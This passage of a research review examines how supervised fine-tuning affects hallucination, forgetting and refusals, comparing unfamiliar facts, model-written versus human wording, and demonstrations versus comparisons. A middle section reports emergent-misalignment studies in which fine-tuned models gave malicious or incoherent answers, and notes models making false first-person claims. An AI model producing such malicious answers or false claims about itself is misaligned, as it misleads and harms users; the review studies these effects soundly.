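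They tested the prediction by fine-tuning copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two sets of four-option exam questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were all B or C. Both models usually chose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. Damage to stored facts could make a model wrong more often, but it would not explain why the second model's wrong answers were B and C.

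Kang and colleagues compared three sets of training answers to trivia questions. When every answer was true, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, it increasingly gave that answer instead. The third set contained the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned them to questions at random. The model trained on this set answered "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so these answers were useful only when the training data had paired them with unfamiliar questions.

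Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, but abstained when it had no penalty.

The same thing can happen in a reward model, which has to score claims about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's answers and another on answers from the Llama model it was built from. Unfamiliar subjects in the second set came mostly with false claims and low scores, so that reward model learned to give lower scores to claims about such subjects. In short biographies, an average of 47% of claims were true after SFT on opening sentences from Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second.

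All of the question-answering experiments included unfamiliar examples in training, so they show what determines what a model guesses, but not whether training on unfamiliar facts makes it guess more often than training on familiar facts alone.

Becker and colleagues come closer to testing this. They took the crowdsourced Open Assistant answers they had edited with Recall Rewrite and made three training sets that differed in the share of factual claims the model already knew. They kept as many factual claims from each answer as the target share allowed. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

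| Known share of factual claims | WildHalu: supported share | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported share | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

The refusal counts are the most informative part of the table. With the same number of refusals in training, the model declined to describe 214 of 500 people when it knew all the claims in the ordinary training answers, but only 13 when half were unknown to it. This resembles the third trivia experiment. A model can learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge if the ordinary answers contain only claims it knows, but once they include unknown claims, ignorance no longer predicts a refusal, and the model answers.

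The supported shares are harder to interpret. They exclude refusals, so a model that declines to describe obscure people will look more accurate. The answers also averaged 16.5 claims in the first set, 13.8 in the second and 12.6 in the third, and accuracy did not fall further between the second and third sets. The experiment is good evidence that unknown claims discourage refusals, but weaker evidence about how accurate the model's answers are.

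A model that stops admitting ignorance may still have information about its limits. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, and found that it became much worse at declining unanswerable questions. They also trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The classifier still worked well on the fine-tuned model, and about 60 training updates on examples of honest answers restored much of the lost behaviour. They conclude that SFT damaged the model's ability to express ignorance more than its ability to recognise it. However, the unanswerable questions in this test rest on false premises, so the classifier might be detecting odd combinations of words rather than anything about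 what the model has learned.

### Known facts that the model loses

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that training on unfamiliar facts damages existing knowledge. They repeated the earlier experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions. They measured what the model retained using a separate set of HighlyKnown facts that never appeared in training.

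Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model memorized the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left the Unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

Their main remedy is a form of self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts only and freeze a copy of it as the teacher. Training then continues on all the facts with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

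$$\text{loss} = \text{SFT loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{average over tokens of } \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

They set λ to 1 and sharpen both sets of probabilities before comparing them. The teacher is only a record of how the model behaved before it was trained on the new facts. Its prompt does not include the demonstration, unlike the teacher's prompt in Shenfeld and colleagues' method.

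The model can still learn an unfamiliar fact. Suppose a demonstration places an unfamiliar town in Greece, while the teacher gives Greece a probability of 4% and Italy 30%. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing Greece towards 100%. With λ = 1, and ignoring the sharpening, the loss is lowest when each country's probability is the average of its demonstrated and teacher probabilities, which gives Greece 52% and Italy 15%. Greece becomes the most likely answer, but the other 48% is still spread across the other countries in the teacher's proportions.

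Kaplan and colleagues compared this with freezing parts of the network. A language model's attention layers move information between positions in the text, while its feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store many of its facts. The researchers also tried several methods that directly limit changes to the weights. The best of these was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

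| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary SFT without new facts | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which suits a developer who only wants to teach a format. Self-distillation limited the loss to about 2 points while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Self-distillation gave similar results on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. For those models, though, Kaplan and colleagues report that training the whole attention block was not restrictive enough, so they had to train only one component of it.

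Facts the model had only partly learned were more fragile. On the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43% under ordinary SFT, while self-distillation kept it near 58%.

Short database facts are not typical fine-tuning data, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's model-written examples. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out the examples containing facts and turned those facts into test questions. It also judged the quality of the trained models' responses on AlpacaEval.

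| Training method | AlpacaEval preferred rate | Held-out known facts, end of training | Change from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

The order is the same as before, but the damage is modest. Ordinary SFT first raised factual accuracy from about 82% to 86.9% over three passes, then lowered it. The final model scored 2.6 points below the starting model, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

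### Why the names matter

If new facts damage old ones, the cause might be a shortage of space in the network or confusion between similar items. To distinguish the two, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries at random. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in.

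The model memorized all the invented facts, whether they were about a million name-like places or a million random identifiers. Accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points with the name-like places, but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. A shortage of storage capacity should have hurt accuracy in both cases, so it probably isn't the main reason for the drop. The loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

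In a further test, Kaplan and colleagues varied the resemblance in steps by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like word with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representation of each invented place and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

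| Type of invented name | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This makes it unlikely that one unusual format caused the difference between names and identifiers. But spelling and meaning changed together across the four conditions, so the results cannot show which matters more.

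Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tried to separate the effects of shared wording and shared meaning, though they studied the wording of questions and worked answers rather than names. They used computer-generated biographies of invented people, some of which a small Qwen model had studied before fine-tuning. Training on unknown people in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Shared wording therefore seems to spread the damage more than shared meaning does.

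Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of names with a simple model of memory. Each subject *x*, such as Milan, has a vector *k*<sub>x</sub> called its key, and each answer *y*, such as Italy, has a vector *u*<sub>y</sub>. The memory is a matrix *W* that adds up the products of the stored pairs, and the score of an answer is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x, \qquad W = \sum_{\text{stored } x} u_{\text{answer}(x)}\, k_x^\top$$

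The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, adds η(*u*<sub>a</sub> − *ū*)*k*<sub>j</sub><sup>⊤</sup> to the matrix, where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* therefore changes by

$$\eta\, \big\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u \big\rangle \cdot \big\langle k_j,\; k_h \big\rangle$$

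The last factor is the overlap between the new key and the old one. If learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1 point, and the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7 with each other, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.7. Milan's answer is safe as long as Italy leads by enough. With many new facts, these pushes accumulate in different directions, and the probability of forgetting a fact is roughly

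$$P(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$$

Here *g* is a decreasing function, *m*<sub>h</sub> is the correct answer's lead before fine-tuning, and *d* is the length of the vectors. Partly known facts presumably have smaller leads, which would explain why the model loses more of them. The formula may also explain why restraining the outputs works better than restraining the weights, since a penalty on the size of a weight change does not depend on which old facts the change affects.

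However, the formula makes the wrong prediction when it uses the measured similarities. The identifiers' average overlap of 0.45 is well above zero, so a million of them give an *S*<sub>h</sub> of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000 × 0.71, or 7,100, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 cannot increase it. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the ten thousand names. Something that all of the model's internal vectors have in common may inflate the measured similarities, in which case the true overlap for identifiers could be much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues offer the account only as a way to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it would get that order wrong here unless researchers measure overlap differently.

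### Two ways of counting errors

Kaplan and colleagues argue that their results count against the idea that the model learns to guess. Both kinds of invented place exposed it to equally many unfamiliar facts, so both should have taught it to guess, yet only one caused much harm. This argument is unconvincing because the harm they measured was not guessing. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their main tests leave out questions whose answers it never knew.

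Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and declines the other 40. After fine-tuning, one version still answers the 60 correctly but invents answers to the other 40, none of which count as hallucinations under Kaplan and colleagues' definition. Another version still declines the 40 but gets 9 of the 60 wrong. It has lost 15% of its knowledge, which wouldn't show up in a study of only unfamiliar questions.

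Kang and colleagues studied errors from guessing, while Kaplan and colleagues studied errors from damaged knowledge, so both can be right. Gekhman and colleagues' accuracy scores mostly reflect lost facts, though the team expected the errors to come from a habit of guessing. Becker and colleagues counted false claims in open-ended answers without checking whether the model had once known the truth, so their totals may include both kinds of error.

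The two mechanisms may also be connected. Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown people reduced the model's attention to the person's name when it produced the answer. A blind guess also depends on the type of question rather than the name. A model that learns to ignore names it doesn't recognize may also start to ignore names it does recognize, and so lose access to facts that are still in its weights. In support of this, Dang and colleagues undid much of the harm by using only known facts for the last 20% of the training data. Accuracy on other known facts then came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training helped less. The added examples did not include the test facts, so the model cannot have relearned them. The apparent forgetting may therefore often be a failure of retrieval.

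This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Self-distillation protects a model's existing knowledge by keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. But if the earlier model already guessed at the lengths of obscure bridges, self-distillation would preserve the guessing too.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Random identifiers allow a cleaner test because they expose a model to unfamiliar facts with little loss of known ones. A researcher could take a model that sometimes admits ignorance and fine-tune three copies on the same known facts and few demonstrations of "I don't know". The first copy would also receive 10,000 more known facts, the second 10,000 facts about random identifiers, and the third 10,000 facts about name-like places. The researcher would then test each copy on real questions that the original model always answered correctly and real questions that it never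 answered correctly.

If unfamiliar facts teach guessing, the second copy should answer more questions about facts the model never knew than the first copy does, while keeping nearly all its known facts. If interference is the whole explanation, the first two copies should behave almost alike, and only the third should get much worse.

A negative result might mean only that the second copy learned to guess when a name begins with "Loc_" and behaves normally with real names. Testing it on new identifiers would show whether this had happened. Invented facts may also differ from the ones in ordinary demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues avoided them partly because a model has usually encountered the subject of a real unfamiliar fact in training, but can't have encountered Bergadena.

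The researcher would also need to measure both kinds of error throughout training, since a habit of guessing might appear in the first few passes through the data and weaken before the last. A blind guess lowers the training loss only until the model memorizes the new facts, and Kaplan and colleagues' models eventually memorized all the invented ones. Damage to known facts, by contrast, grows as the model memorizes more new facts.

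## Does human wording do harm that the model's own wording would not?

A demonstration can be correct and contain only facts the model knows, yet still differ from what the model would have written. If a model would normally write "The bridge opened in 1931", supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on "It opened in 1931" makes the model more likely to start with "It" without teaching it anything about bridges. Several research groups argue that many thousands of such changes damage unrelated abilities, and that training on text closer to the model's own wording does less harm.

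### How improbable words might do damage

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. If *z*<sub>k</sub> is the score of token *k*, *p*<sub>k</sub> its probability and *y* the demonstrated token, the SFT loss changes with each score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.2, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.8. At a probability of 0.95, the strength would be only 0.05. Improbable words therefore cause larger updates, but the strength can never exceed 1. Wang and colleagues, who trained a rewriter by reinforcement learning, make the same point. Some analyses rewrite the SFT gradient in a form that divides by the probability of the demonstration, and they caution that this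 does not make ordinary SFT updates grow without limit.

*MIXSD* (2026) turns the idea into a hypothesis about whole datasets. With θ\* for the weights before fine-tuning and θ<sub>D</sub> for the weights after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, it defines forgetting and mismatch as

$$\mathcal{F}(D) = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_D) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta^*), \qquad \mathcal{N}(D) = \text{average over tokens of } -\ln p_{\theta^*}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

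Here *L*<sub>ref</sub> is the loss on text typical of the original model. The hypothesis is that forgetting rises with mismatch, because training on improbable tokens changes the weights in directions that disturb earlier behaviour. If the model gives the words of "It opened in 1931" probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the mismatch is about 0.47, mostly because of "It". Researchers often report the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the mismatch. It is 1.6 here and would be 1 for text the model predicts with certainty.

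### Skipping the improbable words

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared human solutions with answers written by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on 1,000 algebra problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Its score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on the human solutions, but rose to 55.3% after training on GPT-4's. The model-written answers also had lower perplexity. However, they were about twice as long, and GPT-4 may explain algebra better than the human solutions do. Training on GPT-4's step-by-step expansions of the human solutions, which were even longer, gave only 46.8%, so length is not the whole explanation.

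Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of wording in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They trained chat models on short Python programs and measured the average change on other tasks, including mathematics, science questions and database queries. In one version, they trained on the human answers but skipped every token to which the original model gave a probability below 40%. These made up between a fifth and a quarter of all tokens. The table shows changes relative to each model's original scores.

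| Training text | Perplexity for Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B: other tasks | Llama 3 8B: Python | Gemma 2 2B: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% | −38.2% |
| Human answers rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% | −3.2% |
| The model's own correct answers | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% | −8.1% |
| Human answers, improbable tokens skipped | – | −0.2% | +3.2% | +0.4% |

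The last row shows that human text does not always do harm. The model still had every human word in its context, but was trained only on the words to which it assigned fairly high probability.

Two further results weaken the case that improbable tokens cause the harm. When Wu and colleagues skipped a random quarter of the tokens, Gemma's performance loss on other tasks fell from 38.2% to 8.6%. When they skipped the *most* probable quarter, which left in all the improbable tokens, it fell to 7.9%. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on which tokens they skipped, and it is unclear why. They also trained Llama on the unmodified human answers with a learning rate 200 times smaller. Its performance loss on other tasks shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its Python score rose slightly from where it started. Much of the damage in the table probably came from updates that were too large for this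 dataset, though skipping improbable tokens still gave somewhat better results at the lower rate.

### Rewriting the same solutions

Wang and colleagues measured forgetting on general-knowledge and exam questions after removing the mathematics. The table compares their trained rewriter with ordinary SFT and with self-rewriting from a fixed prompt.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Fixed-prompt rewriting | Trained rewriter |
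|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.3 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.5 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 37.6 |

Part of the rewriter's advantage could come from replacing more of the data. On the 3B model, 75% of its rewrites passed the correctness check, compared with 66% for fixed-prompt rewriting, and the original solution replaced every rewrite that failed. But when Wang and colleagues removed the reward for probable text, 75% of the rewrites still passed and the general score dropped to 39.4. This is good evidence that making the text more probable reduces forgetting. Variety also mattered, because removing the reward for diverse rewrites lowered the score to 40.9.

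### MixSD and the direction of weight changes

The method in *MIXSD* builds each training answer one token at a time. The model predicts each token twice, once with the correct answer in its prompt and once without. The token comes from the prediction made without the answer with probability λ, and from the other prediction otherwise. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on the resulting text.

Suppose the correct answer says that a bridge opened in 1931, which the model didn't know. Both predictions might begin "The bridge opened in", so the draw doesn't affect those words. But without the answer, the model has to guess the year, so a high λ will often put a wrong year into the training text.

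The main tests used facts about invented people, places and organizations, with questions and answers generated from a database. The researchers measured forgetting by averaging scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: new facts recalled | Qwen3-1.7B: other abilities | Qwen3-8B: new facts recalled | Qwen3-8B: other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
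| None | 0% | 56.5 | 0% | 72.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 99% | 14.3 | 100% | 46.1 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 96% | 8.6 | 100% | 66.7 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97% | 40.3 | 97% | 72.4 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 71% | 36.1 | 73% | 70.8 |

With λ = 0, the model is given the fact and writes the whole answer in its own words. This helped the larger model, but the smaller one did worse than with ordinary SFT, so using the model's own wording is not always enough.

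Some of this forgetting may be a learned pattern of answering rather than lost ability. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the small model's errors on a general-knowledge test contained names from the training data. Nearly all the rest were short, template-like answers without any reasoning. The model had learned to treat unrelated questions as if they belonged to the training set. A change of format could cause this as easily as a change of wording.

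The researchers also checked whether larger weight changes go with more forgetting. Across about 40 saved versions of each model size, the correlation was weak, between 0.02 and 0.34. They got a better prediction from the direction of the change:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,\Delta\theta_i^2 \,\big/\, \sum_i \Delta\theta_i^2}{\text{average of all } F_i}$$

Here Δθ<sub>i</sub> is the change in weight *i*, and *F*<sub>i</sub> measures how sensitive the original model's predictions are to that weight. In a model with two weights whose sensitivities are 9 and 1, changing only the first by any amount gives *R* = 9/5 = 1.8, and changing only the second by any amount gives 0.2. The correlation between *R* and forgetting ranged from 0.56 to 0.82. The comparison favours *R* somewhat, because the researchers estimated the sensitivities from examples in the same five tests they used to measure forgetting.

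Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma. Training on human answers and on rephrased answers changed its weights by almost the same amount (5.69 and 5.78 on their measure), yet the human answers did far more damage. So the simple explanation that improbable words do harm by causing larger weight changes is probably wrong or at least incomplete, and where the changes occur seems to matter more than their size.

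### Keeping the words but pushing less hard

If the harm comes from suppressing the model's preferred wording, leaving some probability on the alternatives should help. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Gold-Conditioned Distillation, which keeps the demonstrated text but trains towards the softer predictions of a teacher model that is given the answer. They examined places in tool-use data where the teacher gave other words a plausible probability, such as "mass" instead of "weight". Before training, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the demonstrated word a probability of 10% in these places. SFT raised this to 94%, and Gold-Conditioned Distillation raised it to 86%.

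The effect on forgetting was small. That model's average on five general tests fell from 64.4 to 59.7 with either method, and across four models the softer method's advantage ranged from 0.04 to 0.8 points. Self-distillation on the student's own responses preserved more in three of the four models, perhaps because they learned less. On questions about recent news, it reached only 6% to 10% accuracy on the new material, compared with 36% to 48% for SFT.

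### A theory of why copying overwrites

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) explains the difference between SFT and self-distillation mathematically. It describes reasoning as a walk through a graph whose nodes are reasoning states, such as equations. Similar states form clusters. Moves within a cluster are routine rearrangements, while moves between clusters are the essential steps of a solution. The model solves a task if its walk ends in the right cluster.

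SFT copies complete walks, including the routine moves. In self-distillation, the teacher receives a hint that lists only the essential steps, and training changes only the weights for choices at those steps. The main results rest on two assumptions:

- Related tasks never disagree about an essential step, so they can conflict only over routine moves.
- The pretrained model already handles routine moves well. It almost always reaches a state from which a correct essential step is available, visits each such state often enough, and gives every essential step a small but nonzero probability.

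Under these assumptions, later self-distillation on other tasks never makes a correct essential step of an earlier task less probable, and the guarantee on the earlier task's success rate survives. For SFT, Uemura and Suzuki prove an upper limit:

$$P(\text{old task solved}) \le C_{\text{old}}(1-\theta) + \text{a term that shrinks with training}$$

Here θ is the share of old correct solutions that conflict with the new task, and *C*<sub>old</sub>(1 − θ) is the highest total probability that the model assigned to any 1 − θ of the old solutions before the new training. If a model used ten old solutions equally often and six conflict with the new task, its success rate on the old task eventually falls to 40% or less.

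The argument depends heavily on the first assumption, which rules out the conflicts that could make self-distillation overwrite something important. The hint is also more selective than in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, where the teacher receives the whole demonstration, including its routine wording. In a small experiment, Uemura and Suzuki trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. Its algebra performance dropped sharply under SFT but not under self-distillation. Human wording cannot explain the drop, because they had built the graph from the same model's attempts at the problems.

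### Incoherent answers after benign training

Human text may also affect how sensibly a model answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Most of their data came from GPT-4o, but they also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including correct mathematics answers and ordinary Python functions.

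Training on even benign human data made some answers incoherent, and a grading model classed others as misaligned. This happened after only five to ten training steps. One model trained on Python functions gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and apparently misaligned ones 2% of the time. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning.

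The researchers had GPT-4o minimally rewrite four of the datasets. Many of the changes were hard to notice at a glance, yet models trained on the rewrites were less incoherent and less often misaligned.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI doubt that this is true emergent misalignment, though they do not rule out that human data can cause it. Harmful human datasets were only slightly and inconsistently worse than benign ones. An internal feature associated with toxic characters was not very active here, although it was strongly active after training on harmful synthetic data. Misalignment also rose and fell with incoherence, and it was below 1% in models with little incoherence. They suspect that training on outside text disrupted a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, causing garbled answers, a few of which sounded malicious. In a version of GPT-4o without safety training,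 however, benign human data could raise the misalignment score up to threefold from its initial 7% while the answers stayed coherent, mostly by making the model's existing faults more frequent.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested human text with much darker content. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove web clutter while preserving the content and tone, and a Llama model to write a matching prompt for each document. For a second dataset, GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers, using the documents only as inspiration.

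With 1,000 examples and the same learning rate, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent answers 32.1% of the time after training on the human documents, compared with 10.4% and 9.6% after training on the synthetic pairs. Randomly chosen human documents also caused incoherence without much misalignment, so the dark content was not responsible for the incoherence. In both studies, then, human text was associated more with confused answers than with coherent malice. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the phrasing or the format, since a blog post is an odd reply to a question regardless of who wrote it.

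### Written by a person, or just not by this model

When GPT-4o rewrites training data for GPT-4o, the new text is both machine-written and closer to what the model itself would write. OpenAI's experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Doing so requires text from a second model, or human text to which GPT-4o assigns high probability.

Text from a second model can also cause forgetting. Language models wrote or reformatted much of the mathematics data that Wang and colleagues used, yet ordinary SFT lowered general scores by 17% to 19%. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) makes a more direct comparison with a model that handles images and text. The model's own reasoning interfered less with its earlier knowledge than reasoning written by GPT-4o, and had lower perplexity. The harm therefore does not depend on a human having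 written the text. Human text also need not cause it, since Wu and colleagues trained on human answers with almost no forgetting once they skipped the improbable words.

Human text may still tend to do more harm than another model's text. Mistral wrote neither the human answers nor GPT-4's, but GPT-4's were more predictable to it, and training on them did less damage. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on answers from several other models, and answers with lower perplexity generally did less damage. The most likely explanation is that language models write more like each other than like people, so human-written answers tend to be less probable to a model. A stricter test would train one copy of a model on human answers and another copy on a different model's answers with the same content, length and perplexity. If the human answers still did more harm, something besides improbable wording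 would have to be responsible.

### Statements that are true only from a person

Some statements can be true when a person writes them but false when a language model repeats them, however familiar the wording is. A model that writes "I ate there last summer, and the soup was excellent" makes a false claim about itself. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) had people rate about 900 short dialogues from nine sources. The raters considered 20% to 30% of the utterances in some datasets commonly used to train dialogue systems impossible for a machine.

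LIMA claimed to have used Benadryl on dogs, an example of what a model can learn from people's first-person writing. Its developers filtered out first-person answers only from the Stack Exchange data. In a related error, one of the human datasets in OpenAI's study included answers that referred to a graph the model could not see.

Making the wording more natural for the model would not fix these statements. People often describe meals and journeys in pretraining text, so a model may assign high probability to every word of such a claim. Skipping improbable tokens would leave the claim in the training data, and a rewriter that rewards probable text might even favour it. Recall Rewrite could also miss the claim, because it leaves opinions in place. A developer has to check separately whether each statement would still be true if the model made it.

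## Are people's comparisons a more reliable signal than their demonstrations?

The main reason to expect comparisons to be more reliable than demonstrations is that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. A person comparing a model's answers can reject a false claim such as "I ate there last summer" without having to write a better reply. Early experiments seemed to confirm this expectation, but the best known of them compared carefully trained judges with much less careful writers.

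### Why laboratories turned to comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The demonstrations were about 123,000 short summaries that posters had written of their own posts. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these, the models were trained by reinforcement learning, using a reward model based on about 65,000 comparisons by paid labelers. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained by SFT alone. For models with 6.7 billion parameters, the longer summaries written after reinforcement learning explained about a third of the gap between the two methods.

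The posters wrote for other Reddit users and had no instructions. The labelers were trained, received regular feedback and could question the researchers in a shared chat room. The researchers also dismissed the least accurate labelers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have had labelers spend as much time writing good demonstrations as they spent on comparisons, which the researchers could not afford. Their result therefore shows that comparisons can improve on demonstrations when the comparisons are made more carefully.

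They also found a mismatch between demonstrator and learner in a popular set of news summaries. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was strong and found that 10 of the reference summaries contained information that was not in the article. News sites had probably written these texts as highlights to accompany the article, not as summaries of it. A model trained on them would learn to add facts that are not in its prompt.

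OpenAI's next project used the same team of about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge answers, so the two signals came from people with similar skills and training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that the contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to 33,000. Each ranking contained four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations. But InstructGPT was trained on both the demonstrations and the comparisons, so the result doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved if the contractors had written more demonstrations instead.

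A year later, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were often about as good as those annotators wrote by hand. A model learns little from a demonstration if it can already write an equally good answer, but a person can still pick the better of two answers from the model.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to running the missing test. They trained models of up to eight billion parameters on between 100 and 20,000 examples and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. With fewer than 1,000 examples, training on demonstrations alone (SFT) worked best. With more, a larger share of comparisons helped. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, three quarters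 of them demonstrations. Comparisons alone worked poorly in mathematics, because the base model often answered without writing out any reasoning. Training first on a small set of demonstrations, less than a tenth of the examples, largely fixed this.

This experiment matched the number of examples but not the care that went into them. The summarization data were again Reddit posters' summaries and Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, and GPT-4o annotated the mathematics data. Care matters for comparisons too, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a smaller starting set hardly improved its reward model, while adding curated ones improved it steadily.

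The reliability of people's judgments also depends on the method they use. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 4.73 minutes to score one against an expert's checklist. The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality far more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the checklist scores.

### When writers and judges are both unreliable

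Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable. In most of their experiments, small language models stood in for people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half of the training questions, then had it write demonstrations for the other half, many of which were wrong. They trained a second copy of the small model as a judge by teaching it to pick the correct answer over one from a partly trained version of the same model. A larger model then learned from the flawed demonstrations and judgements.

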